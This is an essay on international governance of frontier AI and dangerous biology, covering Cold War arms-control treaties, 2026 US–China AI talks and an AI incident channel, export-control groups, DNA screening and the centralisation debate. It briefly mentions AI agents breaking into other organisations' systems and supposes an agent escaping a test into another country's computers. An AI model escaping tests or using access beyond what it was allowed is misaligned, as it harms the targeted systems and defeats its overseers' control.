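In July 1963, after years of fruitless talks in larger conferences, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and agreed in less than two weeks to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests with its own instruments. The ban left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The 1972 agreements on missiles between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to check compliance, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. In 1987 the two countries agreed to abolish a whole class of missiles, and inspectors from each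 checked that the other destroyed its share of the 2,692 missiles.

The two governments managed this despite their deep distrust of each other, largely by choosing limits they could check. The same approach would suit a cap on AI chips in large data centres, but not a limit on research into better algorithms.

Such deals last only as long as both governments want them. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating and complaining that China was free to build the same missiles. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026. When the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in November, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

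### The US–China talks on AI

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the White House on 24 September 2026. That morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is", WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026) reported. But by the end of the visit, the two governments had set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose.

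Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reported no details of these or of when the two governments would negotiate them.

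Bessent then said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden made a narrower promise that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

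So far, the two countries have a dialogue, a promised warning channel and an unwritten understanding about weapons, none of which limits what a company may develop. They have continued to compete during the talks. In the week of Bessent's statement, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

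Still, these talks have gone further than anything the United States would accept at the UN. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, yet he made the announcement about joint guardrails. He may find a deal with one rival easier to accept because he can negotiate the terms himself and see what he gets in return.

The warning channel could become useful quite soon if the two governments defined what it was for. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. An AI version might cover the theft of a powerful model's weights, or an agent that breaks out of a test and into another country's computers. The two governments could then agree on common safety tests and, later, a limit on training. Each could threaten to abandon the limit if the other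 cheated, a dangerous threat but a more believable one between two countries than among fifty.

### When other countries catch up

A deal between the United States and China would become less effective as other countries gained the same abilities. Suppose that, without a deal, the United States and China each have a 40% chance of going ahead with a dangerous training run, and ten other countries have a 1% chance each. If the decisions are independent, a deal that both countries keep lowers the chance that anyone goes ahead from 67% to about 10%. If cheaper methods then raise the other countries' chance to 5% each, the risk rises to 40%, even though the United States and China are still keeping the deal.

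A country might not need the most advanced AI to cause harm. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety as rogue bots and Nvidia scandal* (2026) that Chinese models trail American ones but can already "cause some real trouble". Models from a third country, or from a criminal group with stolen weights, could eventually do the same.

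In biology, a bilateral deal would achieve little from the start. If 20 groups each have a 5% chance of performing a dangerous experiment, binding two of them lowers the chance that at least one group performs it only from 64% to 60%.

### Groups of like-minded states

Governments can also form a group larger than two but much smaller than the UN. Nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's nuclear explosion in 1974. Its members, now 48, agree on lists of equipment and materials and on the conditions for exporting them. The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, and now consists of 42 countries and the European Union. Its lists cover chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment such as fermenters. Neither group is based on a treaty, so members can update a list without asking their parliaments to ratify the change.

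These groups make it slower and more expensive to build a weapons programme with foreign parts, but they do not limit what their members do at home. Suppliers outside a group can also sell what its members refuse to sell. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which sold centrifuge technology to Libya, had parts made in Malaysia, which was not a member. Russia and China belong to the nuclear group but not to the Australia Group, which weakens controls on biology.

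National AI safety institutes do more to study the technology. Several governments founded one after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and ten members, including the European Union but not China, launched a network of them in November 2024. Their scientists test models and compare methods, which could give governments a shared way to measure dangers. But the institutes have no power to stop a company's work, and political support for them has been unreliable. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, describes how Britain and the United States renamed their institutes within two years, and how the 2025 summit replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action" in its name. When he wrote, the American government had arranged to examine frontier models before release, but companies took part voluntarily and the tests were classified.

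The G20 includes the United States, China, the European Union and most other places with a large AI industry. In 2019 it endorsed a set of AI principles. It has no permanent staff, inspectors or binding rules, and it works by consensus, so it is mainly useful as a place for leaders to meet and announce a deal they have already made.

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organization as an attempt to shape the rules for AI outside the UN system, although Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing. The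 organization's stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South. It offers membership to countries without AI industries, which the safety institutes' network mostly does not. But China is both its host and the only leading AI developer in it, so the organisation will have difficulty restraining China. If the United States and its allies set standards in one group and China in another, a company or government could choose whichever standards were less strict.

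### National law and control of suppliers

National officials have to make laboratories and companies follow any international agreement, so some controls could start without one. One of the most promising is screening orders for synthetic DNA. The supplier checks who the customer is and compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens. If the sequence matches, a specialist reviews the order and may refuse it. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily, and an industry group estimated that its members had about 80% of the world's capacity to make synthetic DNA.

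That figure exaggerates the protection, because a buyer can choose the supplier. Even if 80% of suppliers screened perfectly, a buyer could get a dangerous sequence by finding one of the other 20%. Screening also misses disguised orders. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. Screening also depends on which sequences are on the list. The scientists who made horsepox bought their DNA from a commercial company.

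Governments could require every DNA supplier to screen orders, and every maker of DNA-printing machines to build in the same checks. In 2024 the American government took a weaker step, telling scientists with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace those rules. Rules tied to public grants also don't cover buyers who pay privately. National screening laws would cost little and be worth having, but they would protect people fully only if nearly every country with a supplier adopted them. An international standard would help, and the BWC's parties or WHO could reasonably write it.

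For AI, the suppliers to control are the makers of advanced chips and of the machines that produce them. American export controls show that one powerful country can restrict other countries' access to computing without a treaty. But they do not restrain American companies, so they do more to preserve America's lead than to make research safer. They also change with the government. Chesterman notes that in January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to the weights of some advanced models, and that the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule.

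The European Union's AI Act applies earlier in development, requiring developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ calculations. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a system that an American company keeps for its own use could fall outside it.

### One central body or many?

Regulation is split among Cold War treaties, export groups and national laws, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines the question using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements.

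A central body can have political power that separate ones lack. The World Trade Organization became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental agreements have no comparable central body, and they have sometimes worked against each other. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged countries to use hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Central bodies are also more efficient, because governments and campaigners can attend one meeting instead of many.

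Negotiations take longer when more countries take part. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38%. A central body may also be unable to adapt when circumstances change, and its failure could damage everything that depends on it. It also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership, because strict rules discourage countries from joining. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement limited its legal obligations so that the United States could join, but the United States later withdrew.

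Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever body seems most likely to give the desired answer. Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body could deter forum shopping, but they also think the practice can sometimes be useful.

They wrote only about AI, but their considerations also apply to biology, often with different results:

| Consideration | Frontier AI | Dangerous biology |
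|---|---|---|
| Political power | A central body could reconcile safety rules with trade rules, but the two leading states could still defy it | It could decide when sharing pathogens should give way to restricting them; WHO and the BWC now handle these separately |
| Efficiency | Few governments have enough AI specialists to attend many forums | One report could replace separate ones to the BWC, WHO and the resolution 1540 committee |
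| Slowness | Companies could train several new generations of models during the talks | The danger also grows, but BWC parties have debated inspections since 1991 without result |
| Brittleness | A badly chosen compute limit would fail everywhere at once | A fixed list of pathogens would miss new organisms |
| Breadth or depth | Strict rules for a few states matter more at present | Wide membership matters more |
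| Forum shopping | Developers could seek out the most lenient group | Moving a blocked proposal from Geneva to WHO might rescue it |

Going by the table, a small, strict agreement seems the better start for AI, and a broad one for biology. This would mean separate institutions, which would lose some of the benefits of a central body. But a single authority would have to use one kind of membership for two very different problems.

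Cihon and colleagues warned that locking in an inadequate central body could be worse than having none. They recommended neither centralisation nor fragmentation in general, and advised watching whether the existing patchwork organised itself. That advice was reasonable in 2020, but the patchwork has since grown much faster than it has organised itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* describes 2025 as the year when people in the debate gave up on global coherence.

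### Does it take a crisis?

Chesterman, reviewing a later book by Maas, argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN followed the Second, and the IAEA followed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He thinks AI is harder still because it moves quickly, people disagree about the danger, and private companies decide what to build and when. He writes as someone who has worked on the UN's own plans, as principal researcher for Guterres's advisory body on AI.

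He makes an exception for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, which governments negotiated quickly. It covered a few chemicals that a small number of companies made and could replace. A ban on creating mirror bacteria would be similar in some ways, since nobody's livelihood depends on them. A limit on frontier AI would be much more like climate policy, where countries agree on the problem but still struggle to act.

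A crisis also doesn't guarantee success. The Baruch Plan failed within 18 months of Hiroshima, and the agency founded in 1957 was far weaker. Waiting for a catastrophe would be a poor strategy because the first one might kill a large part of humanity. But a near miss can be enough to bring about an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, and within ten months they had a hotline and a test ban. The US–China channel for AI incidents followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems. If crises create brief opportunities, governments would benefit from having a draft treaty and trained inspectors ready before the next one.

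### Who would control the authority?

Cihon and colleagues point out that a single global authority would give lobbyists a single target. But if there were many small bodies, only rich countries and companies could afford to send people to all of them. An AI authority would probably need engineers from the companies it regulated, and its staff might come to see the risks as those companies did. Published decisions, independent funding and rules against moving directly between the companies and the authority would reduce this problem but not remove it.

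Members could also use safety rules to protect their own lead. In September 2026, the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies to pace frontier development. A Chinese government spokesperson dismissed the idea as unfair and as an attempt to hold back Chinese competition, according to WVIA. This suspicion is hard to dispel, because an identical limit on every country would still leave the leader ahead. Under the nuclear system, the nuclear powers answered a similar complaint by promising help with peaceful technology and eventual disarmament. They have not disarmed, so other countries would reasonably want the leaders in AI to take on their obligations from the first day and face the same inspections as everyone else.

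Developing countries have made the same argument about biology for decades. Iran and other countries have complained that the Australia Group's export controls violate their right to peaceful scientific exchange under Article X of the BWC. Members of the group reply that Article III forbids them to pass on anything that could help someone make a biological weapon. The treaty does not specify who decides disputed cases.

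At present the exporter decides alone. An international authority could improve this by requiring exporters to give reasons, hearing appeals from buyers and arranging a safer substitute, such as work at a shared laboratory or remote use of an AI model. Importing countries would still depend on others, so some would prefer to keep the right to develop the technology themselves.

### The freedom to do research

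Scientists can appeal to human rights law. Under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966, governments agree to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". China is a party, but the United States has signed and never ratified it. This freedom also has practical value, because nobody can tell in advance which research will produce a vaccine. Chesterman cites American stem cell research, which fell behind other countries' after restrictions in 2001.

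However, the covenant allows governments to restrict this right by law for the general welfare, and most scientists already accept that they may not experiment on people without consent. A rule against creating a mirror bacterium would leave almost all of biology open. It would be much easier to defend than a rule against research that "brings superintelligence closer", because scientists could not know which research the second rule covered. Governments should have to produce stronger evidence for broader restrictions, and a scientist who loses a licence should be able to appeal to somebody other than the official who made the decision.

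### Emergency powers

Talk of catastrophe can also justify powers that people would otherwise refuse. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who also worked on the study of centralisation, argued that a small and unrepresentative group had shaped research on existential risk. They feared that this could lead to dangerous remedies, including mass surveillance and emergency rule. They wanted far more people to have a say in which risks mattered and what to do about them.

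The UN's record supports their concern. In 2001 the Security Council ordered states to act against terrorism without defining it, and some governments used the resulting laws against journalists and opponents. If the Council issued a similarly vague order to suppress dangerous research, an authoritarian government might close the laboratory of a scientist it disliked and tell the Council that it was complying.

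Precise definitions, review by courts and public evidence would all help. Restrictions on research should expire unless the treaty's members renew them, so that a temporary measure does not become permanent through inattention. The inspectors' mandate should not expire this way, because a single veto could then end it, as Russia's veto ended the panel on North Korea.

Some critics would object to any global authority, however carefully governments designed it. A world of national agencies and small agreements is safer from tyranny because no one body controls everything, but it is more exposed to a single laboratory that no agreement covers. The choice depends partly on how likely such a laboratory is to cause a catastrophe, which nobody can estimate well.

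### Opening a small agreement to everyone

A few governments can make an agreement among themselves and later open it to all. The three countries that negotiated the 1963 nuclear test ban opened it to every state three days after signing, and more than 100 joined. France and China did not join, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with the two superpowers, which presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in August 1967. Other countries then won changes, including a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the result in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4. The Assembly could not make the treaty binding, but its approval helped the treaty gain acceptance from most of the world.

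The Security Council can also make a small group's rules binding on other countries. When it imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, it used control lists that groups of exporting countries had drawn up, which made the lists binding on every UN member in dealings with North Korea. It could do the same with a list of AI chips or DNA sequences if the permanent members agreed.

A US–China agreement on AI could follow this path. The two governments would first test inspections on each other, then invite other countries with large data centres to join, and finally take a treaty to the General Assembly. Countries that joined later would need some power to change the terms, as such countries had in 1968. Otherwise, they would have little reason to accept rules that others had written.

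Opening an agreement to more countries does not fix its faults. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the BWC in August 1971, and the General Assembly endorsed the convention that December. Neither draft provided for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Any change to the convention now has to satisfy about 190 governments instead of two.
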